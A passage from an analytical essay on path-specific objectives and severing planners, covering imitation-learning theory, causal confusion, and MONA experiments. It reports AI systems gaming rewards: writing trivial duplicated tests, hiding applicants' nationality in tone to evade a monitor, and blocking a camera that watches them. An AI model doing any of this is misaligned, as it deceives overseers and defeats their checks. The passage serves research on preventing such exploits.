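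Newer results are less favorable to the student, at least when actions are continuous quantities such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the training error is small, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) addresses this by rounding the actions to a finite set, which makes the logarithmic loss usable again. *Action Chunking* has the student commit to several actions at a time and adds noise while the teacher is acting, so the records include some recoveries.

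A student may also be too small to represent its teacher. For that case, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of the bound by Foster and colleagues with an extra term for the distance between the teacher and the closest policy the student can represent. More records don't shrink that term. The bound measures distance by runs in the training world, where the rule "never push people" is at distance zero from the planner. If a small network can represent that rule but not the severed calculation, the extra term is zero even though the student doesn't sever the causal path.

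All these theorems compare student and teacher in the environment where the teacher's records were made. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent has an internal model of the world, that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the agent picks the decision that is best according to its model. Even under these stronger assumptions, the agent's behavior in training only partly determines what it will do elsewhere.

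Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in training but differ on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. For these patients, the first model gives treatment 1 a success probability of 0.8 and treatment 0 a probability of 0.2. The second model gives treatment 1 a probability of 0.4 and treatment 0 a probability of 0.8. Someone who had only watched the system in training could not tell which treatment it would prefer for these patients.

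Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behavior to rule out any decision. Accurate knowledge of several environments narrows the possibilities. But their theorems describe what an observer can deduce, and training doesn't choose at random among the possibilities that remain. A student might reliably learn the cut even though other policies would also fit its records. Whether it would depends partly on how networks behave.

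### Brake lights

Networks trained by imitation do learn substitute rules, and giving them more information can make this worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly on the recordings, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. The other network sees the same images with the dashboard masked and learns to watch the pedestrians.

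To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave some students the previous action as an extra input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. All the students had almost no error on records they hadn't trained on, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the students that saw the previous action predicted the held-out records better but played worse. An earlier driving experiment, which de Haan and colleagues reanalyze, showed the same pattern. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

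Testing a student on held-out records from its severing planner would therefore be a poor check. Those records come from the same planner in the same world, so any substitute rule that fits the training records will fit them too.

The severing planner's choice doesn't depend on the sign from the previous section, which shows how easily the person gives way. In the vocabulary of causal confusion, the sign is therefore a nuisance variable, like the brake light. Suppose people who give way easily have usually wandered off the path by themselves. A student could then learn to read the sign instead of looking for the person and still agree with the planner in nearly every record. Its choices would depend on how easily people give way, even though it isn't trying to move anyone. A failure of the invariance therefore doesn't always indicate manipulation.

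Masking the dashboard works because a driver doesn't need the brake light, but the same fix would not suit a student of the severing planner. The student needs to know where the person is, so hiding the person's position would remove the legitimate use of that information along with the unwanted influence.

De Haan and colleagues propose a more selective remedy. They train a single network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then look for the subset the teacher actually uses, either by querying the teacher about situations in which the candidates disagree or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. Either method may work with an ordinary teacher, but the two can give opposite results with a severing one. When queried about the bell, the planner will return "long way". Comparing ordinary rewards in a world with a bell would instead favor the candidates that ring it,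 by 10 points to 1, and so reject those that preserve the cut.

Researchers still treat causal confusion as an open problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as unresolved even in large pretrained robot models that take instructions in words. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to keep a network from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. A planner has no gaze to record, but a developer can inspect its cut model to see which variables affect the score.

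Work on those large models also suggests what kind of data would help. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot policy on one instruction filmed from one camera position and a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to choose its task by the viewpoint.

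They analyze such data as two batches of recordings with nothing in common. If $C$ is the total variety within the batches, in bits, then the strength of the association between the relevant and the irrelevant feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

The association is perfect with no variety and falls to 0.25 with 12 bits of variety. But under the paper's assumptions, the irrelevant feature can still be used to tell which batch a recording came from, however large $C$ becomes. Overlap between the batches, such as the same object filmed from both positions, breaks that link.

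The severing planner's records have a similar gap. Even if a developer varied the weather, the person's clothes and the layout of the river, "pushing" would still coincide with "moving the person" in every available plan. The records need cases where one happens without the other, such as a bell that moves the person without a push, or a crate on the path that would allow a push that moves no one.

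### Which fitting rule would training favor?

When several rules fit the records equally well, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Networks tend to fit data with simple functions, so one way to compare the rules is by how many bits each takes to write down.

The argument from description length treats a trained network as a compact program. It assumes that pretraining, the initial training on a large general body of data, has already given the network a world model made of reusable functions, perhaps including one that predicts how a person will respond to something. Further training on a specific task adds a short program that calls these functions. The argument treats this training as a random choice among all the programs that fit the task's records perfectly, with odds that depend only on length. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a program 20 bits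 longer than another is about a million times less likely.

Under these assumptions, calling a function costs about

$$-\log_2(\text{that function's share of all calls})$$

bits. The network pays one bit more for a function it calls half as often. A program that gets some of the records wrong has to store the corrections, and it pays for each of them in full.

By this measure, the simplest student may do no planning of its own. If the world model already contains a function that predicts the severing planner, the student can call that function and output the prediction. This is a fifth rule, "do what the planner would do", and it agrees with the planner in all three test cases if the prediction is accurate. The rule may also take few bits to specify, because picking out one item from the trillion best-known things in the world takes about 40 bits, however long a full description of the item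 would be. Publishing accounts of a decision procedure could therefore make it easier for a network to adopt, by making it better known.

Evan Hubinger's proposal in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* relies on models of roughly this type. Such a model optimizes for producing the action that some trusted process would produce, and reasons about consequences only to work out what that action is. A commenter objected that a model that imitates a deceptive process will deceive. Hubinger agreed, and answered that one should imitate a process that isn't deceptive. A severing planner looks like a reasonable candidate, at least for deception that works through the path the planner ignores.

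Instead of learning to do what the planner would do, a policy could learn to be a training-set predictor, which outputs whatever the records would most likely show. A training-set predictor also ignores the consequences of its output. Nobody could tell the two apart on the records, and if a logging fault had corrupted some entries, the predictor could reproduce them directly, while the planner's imitator would have to store corrections. But the predictor can do very badly in unfamiliar situations. If the person is already off the path, a predictor whose records show only the long way may well choose the long way again.

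Under the same assumptions, imitators that ignore consequences are usually simpler than models that imitate only to hide some other goal. This is mildly reassuring about scheming, but it has little bearing on the rules in the table, which are simple shortcuts with no hidden goal.

The assumptions are also very strong and don't hold for current networks, which seem to work more by circuits and interpolation than by short programs. Training may be unable to reach the shortest program, or may reach different programs depending on the order of the data. Researchers don't agree on which measure of simplicity networks follow. The bit counts are still useful for seeing where people would disagree about the cut.

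Severance may reduce what the student has to learn. An ordinary planner needs a model of how people respond to pushes, bells and everything else it might do to them. A severing planner with a fixed baseline never uses such a model when it scores a plan, so a student can reproduce all its choices without acquiring one. A small network trained only on the planner's records might never learn that bells move people. It would then take the long way instead of ringing the bell, as the planner does, because it had not learned that ringing would help.

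This is plausible for a narrow robot controller, but much less so for a student that starts as a large pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about how people respond to what others say and do. For such a student, the cut is an extra instruction to disregard a link it has already learned. The agent in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* is designed this way. Hubinger concedes that it takes LCDT "a bunch of bits" to specify what an agent is, and for that reason doubts that a final solution will look much like it. A path-specific cut needs no general concept of an agent, but it must specify the delicate state and its baseline.

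I find the second case stronger for the systems that most worry proponents of severance, because those systems would have to understand people well to be useful.

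## What a policy learns from path-specific rewards

A developer can also use rewards to teach a policy the severance, by leaving one causal path out when scoring each of its actions. Unlike a policy trained by imitation, this policy tries actions that a planner with the path severed would have rejected, and it receives scores for them.

In the barging world, an untrained policy sometimes pushes the person into the river. With a fixed baseline, the developer scores the push by simulating the rest of the run with the person still on the path. At a discount of 0.9, the push then earns at most 0.9, while taking the long way immediately earns 1, so training discourages the push.

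Each action needs its own simulation. After a real push, the person is in the river, and the short way then correctly scores 10. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If the developer gave it these step-by-step scores, it would credit the push with 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the training signal would again include the severed path, even though each individual score excluded it.

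Random pushes rule out "always go the long way", as a planner's accidents would, but a policy that follows "never push people" or "never harm people" still earns the top score at every step. If the training world contains a bell, the policy will probably ring it at some point and receive a reward of 0.9. Rewards can therefore correct a substitute rule for any way of moving the person that the policy tries in training, but they give no direct information about ways it never tries.

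Cutting a causal path sometimes removes the whole reward. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes two games in which one player could gain by deceiving another. In a war game, the designers cut the link from the first player's move to the second player's decision during training, and the first player learned to play without deceiving. In the other game, the first player could score only by influencing the second, so cutting that link made every policy optimal and the first player learned nothing.

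A flat reward like that gives training nothing to correct. A network that started from random weights would go on acting more or less at random. A pretrained language model would start with the habits of persuasion it had learned from human writing, and a reward that ignored persuasion would do nothing to remove them.

### What the theorem covers

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the path-specific score has no incentive to control the delicate state. They delete the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's current and later actions, and from the rest of the world at those steps. In the resulting modified world, the delicate state follows its baseline whatever the agent does. Up to a constant, the path-specific score in the real world equals the ordinary total reward in the modified world, so the same policies are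 optimal for both. No chain of arrows in the modified world runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so these policies have no incentive to control that state.

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, and a nearly optimal one can still push the person often. In the barging world, a push lowers the score by only 0.1, so a policy that pushes half the time still averages 0.95, within 5 percent of the best possible score.

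Unfamiliar situations are a separate problem because training raises the policy's average score only over the situations it meets. A policy can be optimal in a training world without a bell and still do anything when it first encounters one. The theorem would apply in a world with a bell only if the policy were also optimal there, which training without a bell doesn't ensure.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

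The developer can compute the score for effects within a single time step from experiments that measure how people with given tastes respond to each article. Experiments are generally not enough to compute it for effects over several steps.

Suppose a site usually shows article A, which serves as the default, and the developer wants to score article B. In experiments, half the users return the next day whichever article they saw. Returning turns a user into a football fan, and on the third day the site gets one click from every user who both returned and became a fan. Tastes are the delicate state. To score B, the developer needs to know whether each user would return after B and what her tastes would have been after A. In this calculation she clicks only if she would have returned in both cases, so B's score is

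$$P(\text{returns after B and would have returned after A}).$$

The score is 0.5 if the same users return after either article, and 0 if B attracts exactly the users whom A puts off. If the two kinds of user look alike, no experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody can show one user both articles on the same day. The data only bound the score between 0 and 0.5. Assuming that the two hypothetical returns are independent would give 0.25.

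The trouble comes from the user's return, which affects the click both directly, by a path that counts, and through her tastes, by the path that doesn't. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed in 2005 that a variable with this double role makes a path-specific effect impossible to identify from experiments. In a task with several steps, much of what an action changes at the first step has this role, because it can go on to affect both later rewards and the delicate state.

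A simulator avoids this problem because it can replay the same chance events after a different action. But its designer has already decided which users return, and two simulators that fit the same data can give B different scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive if the values filled in for the delicate state don't depend on the action. A policy trained on a bad simulator may therefore make poor recommendations but have no incentive to change users' tastes.

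### A recommender trained with the cut

The main experiment in the 2022 paper uses a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built to study how learning systems come to change their own users. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 units, take as input which users are visiting and choose an article for each, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users grow slightly more interested in whatever they are shown.

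Gradient descent adjusts each network's weights to improve its recommendations, and every 10 steps population-based training replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. A network that has made its users' tastes more predictable tends to score well, so copying can spread the tendency to change users' tastes even if no network predicts that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the cut to the score that decides which networks get copied. They treated tastes as delicate but loyalty as something the recommender may influence, because they thought a site could legitimately win loyalty through good service. They tried all three kinds of baseline (fixed, state and policy), with a random recommender as the policy baseline.

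They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three versions reduced the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training, and the one with the random-recommender baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. An earlier remedy from Krueger, which moves the recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

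Cutting the causal path did not stop users' tastes from drifting. Even a random recommender changed tastes somewhat, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it moves their tastes faster, whatever its incentives. The comparison with random recommendations therefore can't separate the remaining drift caused by accuracy from that caused by imperfect training.

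This is good evidence that a severed score changes what selection produces, but weaker evidence about what the surviving networks learned. Their inputs include the type of user but not how easily that user's tastes move, so a change in how easily those tastes move would not affect the networks' choices, with or without the cut.

### Cutting the path through later rewards

Some methods don't need to simulate the delicate state. In decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent takes one action while the overseer rates another, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action taken corrupts the ratings, the inflated rating goes to the other action. Tampering that inflates every rating equally therefore gains no advantage on average. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a path-specific objective whose baseline is a fresh sample from the agent's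 policy.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes a broader cut. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything it can expect to earn afterwards. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues drop the second part and add an overseer's judgment of the action:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward in situation $s_i$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action will help later. The overseer must give this approval without seeing how things turn out. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

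The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares an agent's incentives under ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, causal paths run from the current action through each later state to each later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the score for the current action and don't affect anything that does. The agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by making the overseer easier to mislead later.

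The team tested MONA in three environments, each with a multi-step exploit. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same supervision in each, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting later rewards reinforce earlier actions.

#### Writing tests and then code

The first environment gives a programming problem to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model writes ten tests and then code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The reward for the code depends on the fraction of those tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

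After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was exploiting the setup heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code then returned the list unchanged. Every test was correct, and the code passed them all. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

Across ten random seeds, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that neither model had written. Both models wrote some easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them, because MONA kept the reward for passing the tests from reaching the step where the model wrote them.

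MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. For example, at the second step, a model could write code that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer, without relying on any later reward.

#### Reviewing loans

In the loan environment, the model summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The summary should leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any reference to it. The team built the data so that ignoring nationality would make the model's decisions less accurate. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, flipped 30 percent of those labels at random, and then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English.

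The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A model that uses only income and expenses is right 70 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.4. Over five seeds, MONA reached roughly that level and ordinary training exceeded it, although both kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained the ordinary way had begun to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries for applicants identical except for nationality, it called the Welsh woman's debt-to-income ratio "very low" and warned that the English woman's income left her "very little disposable income".

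To confirm this, the team swapped the nationality on the training applications and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The reward would fall from 1 to −1 for a model that decided only by nationality, and stay at 0.4 for one that used only income and expenses. The ordinary learner's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

In another run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model could earn extra reward by mentioning nationality openly. The ordinary learner still didn't mention it and kept conveying it through tone. The team thinks Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training and so seldom tried it. A reward can't reinforce an action the policy never takes. By the same reasoning, a severed score may fail to remove an old habit if the policy never tries the alternative.

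#### Blocking a camera

Camera Dropbox is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, so an agent that doesn't block the camera can score only once. The agent can get both boxes into the hole if it first pushes one in front of the camera.

The team computed the approval from the value of each situation to an ideal policy that delivers one box and stops, and added random noise in some runs. An agent that looked one step ahead never learned to block the camera. As the team counted rewards from more steps ahead, blocking became more common, though the agent also solved the task more reliably. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but in some settings it did so without blocking the camera even when the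 noise was large.

The team also trained neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the team's released data and found that the ordinary network blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs, while the MONA network never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA also trained the habit out of a network that began by always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep a policy from discovering the exploit. But the approval came from a policy that already knew the right behavior, and it would be hard for a human overseer to know this on a difficult task.

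### How approval can restore the path

An obvious way to make approval more accurate is to base it on what happens next. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then used the resulting reward as approval for that summary. Because the frozen copy never learned, the model in training could not develop a code shared between its summaries and its later decisions.

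The exploit returned anyway, because the model learned to write warmer summaries for Welsh applicants and their tone swayed the frozen copy, even though it had not been trained to look for tone. Changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the decision. The approval had restored the causal path from the summary through the decision to the score. The 2022 paper's rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, even indirectly, forbids the same mistake.

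The result complicates MONA's apparent advantage over imitation, which at best matches its teacher. The team prove that the MONA policy earns at least as much as an expert policy if approval equals the reward the expert would go on to collect after the action. The frozen copy's reward estimates this kind of quantity, with the frozen copy as the expert. If the reward is flawed, approval that accurately predicts future reward will also favor actions that set up an exploit of the flaw.

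In the paper's ranking, approval is safest when the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, but this is very restrictive because the agent then learns only plans that the overseer could carry out. The team expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action looks, assuming the agent will continue but without watching it do so. Even a prediction market carries some risk, because traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning why.

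Heath tried replacing Camera Dropbox's ideal approval with something closer to what a developer might have. One simple classifier predicted the chance of intended behavior, another predicted the chance of camera blocking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best such run showed no blocking, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

That result is hard to interpret. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings used a single random seed. The policy failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to block a camera. As Heath acknowledges, the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior, good or bad. Longer training might produce a competent and honest policy, or it might bring the exploit back.

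### Behavior outside training

None of these experiments gave a policy trained on a severed score a new way to use the severed path. The recommenders stayed in their training simulation. The coding model faced unseen tests, but for the same kind of problem. The MONA team tried larger grids and versions of Camera Dropbox in which blocking the camera took more boxes, but trained new agents for each one. Heath's harder version of the grid was also a training environment.

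The nationality swap is the closest test. In training, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and the swap broke that link. The MONA model still passed, so its success did not depend on the link. Everything else stayed the same, including the form of the applications, the model that read the summary, and how much a slanted summary could influence the decision. Nobody tested whether the policy would write the same summary after learning that the reader is unusually sensitive to tone, as a policy that severs the causal path should.

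### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted reasoning?

Researchers were debating what training like MONA's does to a policy well before these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 argument against such training by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. In Ngo's sense, training is myopic if it rewards each action only for the next step. Reasoning is myopic if the agent doesn't choose actions for their long-term consequences. Ngo argued that myopic training gives no particular reason to expect myopic reasoning.

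The argument starts from the fact that useful approval has to take the future into account. Suppose an overseer approves of planting a seed because it leads to a harvest. A policy that can foresee the harvest will be better at predicting what the overseer approves of, so myopic training can reward long-term planning just as ordinary training does. Ngo made this exact. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, let $s'$ be the situation that follows, and let $\gamma$ be a discount. Then an ordinary agent that maximizes its total discounted reward will rank actions in the same way if its reward is

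$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

If planting earns an approval of 9, harvesting earns 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the formula gives a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for planting and, if nothing follows the harvest, 10 for harvesting. The same foresight produces a high score under either scheme.

The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. Ngo accepted that an agent able to raise its own rewards would behave differently under the two schemes, but doubted that this mattered much in practice. Ngo argued that tampering with a training program is hard to do by accident, so an agent that did it would probably already have wanted to, and the real task was to stop it from acquiring that aim.

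Manipulating the overseer is easier to discover by accident, and Ngo thought myopic training offered little protection against it. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI. The overseer has to predict the rest of the novel to judge the first paragraph, and a good enough prediction will contain the propaganda. A prediction too vague to persuade anyone may also be too vague for supervising difficult work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before it flies.

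Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed with the central point that myopic training need not lead to myopic reasoning, and thought it not particularly likely to in a generally intelligent system. Shah still defended approval, arguing that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic outcome score well, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. One example was a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each steering decision would not have approved of going around in circles.

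Ngo replied that a person watching the race could just as well have corrected the reward. The underlying disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, at least when the overseer is more capable than the agent. Ngo expected that supervising a really capable agent would force the overseer to go back to predicting outcomes, and that observing the outcomes would then be easier than predicting them.

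Evan Hubinger cared more about myopic reasoning than about myopic training, and argued that imitation differs from approval. When an overseer judges the model's output, that output can influence the judgment. In imitation, the overseer produces its own answer, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it. The model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the overseer, because the overseer never evaluates the model's answer. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception, but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods.

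Hubinger's point is a reason to distill a severing planner rather than have someone approve of the student's actions, but it doesn't settle what the student learns. Ngo asked what would lead training to select a model that tries to match the overseer rather than one that pursues the overseer's goal, since both would give the same answers. The same question applies to the substitute rules in the barging world.

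Ngo's equivalence matters less when the approval itself leaves out a path. If the approval is a severing planner's score, it is still equivalent to some long-term reward, so training still favors foresight about the paths the score includes. But predicting how an action will move the delicate state doesn't help the policy predict the score, so training doesn't reward that kind of foresight. It also doesn't penalize a pretrained model for already having it. A human overseer's approval may not leave out the path at all, since people who foresee that an action will win someone over may well approve of it for that reason.

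The MONA paper takes a similar view of its method, noting that even perfect optimization would not guarantee the absence of multi-step exploits. It gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best route and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a route that ends at −91. A myopic agent could reach an exploit in the same way, if the first move toward it also happened to look best at the time. The paper considers this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for exploits, and considers it highly unlikely that a myopic agent would find a complicated one by luck. This argument concerns what the training rewards, so it gives less reassurance about a model that could already plan before this training.

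## What happens in situations unlike the training data

A trained policy can end up in unfamiliar situations because of its own mistakes or because the world has changed. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, treat the two causes separately. They train a drone's policy to match its teacher more closely, which limits the policy's errors, and add a controller that corrects for disturbances in flight. DAgger also deals with the policy's own errors. Changes in the world matter more for severance, because even a policy that makes no mistakes can encounter a bell for the first time.

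A planner can adapt to a changed world by changing its model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a shift as an intervention on the planner's causal model. The planner can evaluate policies under a known shift, or track which shifts are likely when the shift is unknown. A planner that severs causal paths could do the same with its cut model. A student with frozen weights has no such model to edit, unless training happened to produce one.

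### Four changes that test a cut

The barging world can illustrate all four. The long way is worth 1, the short way is worth 10, and a person blocks the short way.

The agent may gain a new way to affect the same person, such as the bell. The severing planner ignores the bell, but a student that learned "never push people" rings it. Not every student can run into this problem. A controller that outputs only motor commands can't ring a bell until someone connects a command to the bell, but a language model can use a new tool as soon as its prompt describes it.

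A new channel can also make the cut fail in the planner itself, because a cut protects only one variable and the planner may affect a person through others. Suppose the person on the path holds the key to a drawbridge, which opens a third route worth 8. If the designer made only the person's position delicate, the planner's model still includes the effect of its words on what the person does with the key. Getting the key and crossing is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so if a lie is more likely to work than a request, the planner lies, and so does a faithful student. LCDT would cut this path because handing over the key is a decision.

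The agent may also meet a new kind of agent that nobody has labeled as an agent. If a delivery robot blocks the path and only people's positions are delicate, the severing planner pushes the robot into the river and collects 9. A shopping site has a similar problem when software assistants start buying on customers' behalf. A planner that ignores its influence on customers' beliefs could still plan to mislead the assistants.

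A student may learn a different rule from the planner's about what not to move. If training showed only people standing on the path, the records fit "don't move people", "don't move anything that moves by itself" and "don't move anything upright". A student that learns the second rule won't move the robot, though the planner would. A student that learns the third may push aside a seated person, which the planner would never do.

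The severed path may become stronger or more rewarding than it was in training. If the reward for the short way rises from 10 to 100, the severing planner still takes the long way, because in its model the person never moves. But suppose the student has instead learned to subtract 20 points for moving a person. In training, a push was worth 9 − 20 = −11, so the student always took the long way. It also leaves the bell alone, since ringing it moves the person. When the reward for the short way is 100, pushing is worth 90 − 20 = 70, and the student pushes. Its choice differs from the planner's once that reward exceeds about 23.

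Side effects that were harmless in training may become harmful. Suppose the long way always ended at the gate that knocks the person into the river, but the river was ankle-deep in training, so nobody got hurt, and now it is deep. The severing planner still goes through the gate, because it places no value on the person's safety. A student that learned "never harm people" also went through the gate in training, but now stays put. A recommender can go wrong in the same way if its new users are more impressionable, because a planner with a fixed baseline keeps making the same recommendations while the users' tastes drift faster.

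A student that copies the planner faithfully is therefore not necessarily safe. With the drawbridge, the robot and the deep river, a perfect copy causes harm that a student with a cruder rule may avoid.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its training wasn't meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

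In the same year, Shah and colleagues collected cases in which the training reward was correct throughout. In one, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing points.

Neither group trained agents with a severed path, but the pattern is relevant to whether the cut survives in unfamiliar situations. A student that keeps its skill at reaching the ice cream but loses the cut is more dangerous than one that forgets how to walk when it sees a bell, which is useless but fairly harmless. Examples like CoinRun show that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal.

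### Safety limits on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how well a trained restriction holds when conditions differ from training. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They compared eight algorithms designed to maximize a reward while keeping a safety penalty within a limit. Each policy was trained on one patient and then tested on nine others, who absorbed insulin and responded to it differently. The policies couldn't observe these traits directly.

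The team wanted blood glucose to stay in its target range more than 80 percent of the time, and a risk index that penalizes dangerous highs and lows to stay below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on average for the training patients, but all seven missed both for unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 percent, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40 percent of the time even for its training patients. The tests covered seven simulated days, while training used one-day scenarios, so the longer run may explain part of the drop.

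Kwon and colleagues then filtered the policies' actions at run time. Their filter combines each of the policy's most probable doses with every possible meal. A learned model, adjusted to the patient using recent readings, predicts the glucose curve for each combination. The filter penalizes any action predicted to take glucose too low or too high. It also prescribes carbohydrates whenever glucose is already below 60 mg/dL.

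For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the filter raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. Across all 24 combinations of algorithm and patient group (type 1, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one), 2 met both safety limits without the filter and 14 met them with it. Filtering did little for PCPO because the filter mostly chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability.

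These policies learned to avoid bad results, and their training did not involve cutting a causal path. The experiment still suggests that a cut that exists only in trained weights could be fragile, because it shows how quickly a restriction learned from a narrow set of cases can fail. The filter helps because, like a planner, it predicts consequences anew for each patient. A filter meant to preserve severance would also need the path cut in its model. If it searched for high scores using an accurate, uncut model, it would recommend the bell.

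### A chess engine without its search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. They collected about 530 million positions from human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A network with 270 million weights then learned to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move without searching and picks the best.

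The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, while its teacher reached 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's occasional tactical errors may do more damage against programs, and that people resign lost games that the network might have failed to win. The ratings may also be hard to compare because they come from different pools of players.

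Two of the network's weaknesses come from information that its training left out. A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a repetition is near. The network also sometimes switches between winning plans when it is winning easily, and ends up with a draw or even a loss. This happens because the team recorded a 100 percent chance of winning whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, however many moves the checkmate would take. The team added a separate check for each problem, and the second check uses Stockfish itself.

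A student trained to imitate a severing planner could fail in both ways. If its inputs omit the information that determines the planner's baseline, it can't apply that baseline. Coarse labels could do more damage. If a developer rounded the planner's scores of 1 and 0.9 to the same label, the tie that discounting had broken would return, and the student might barge.

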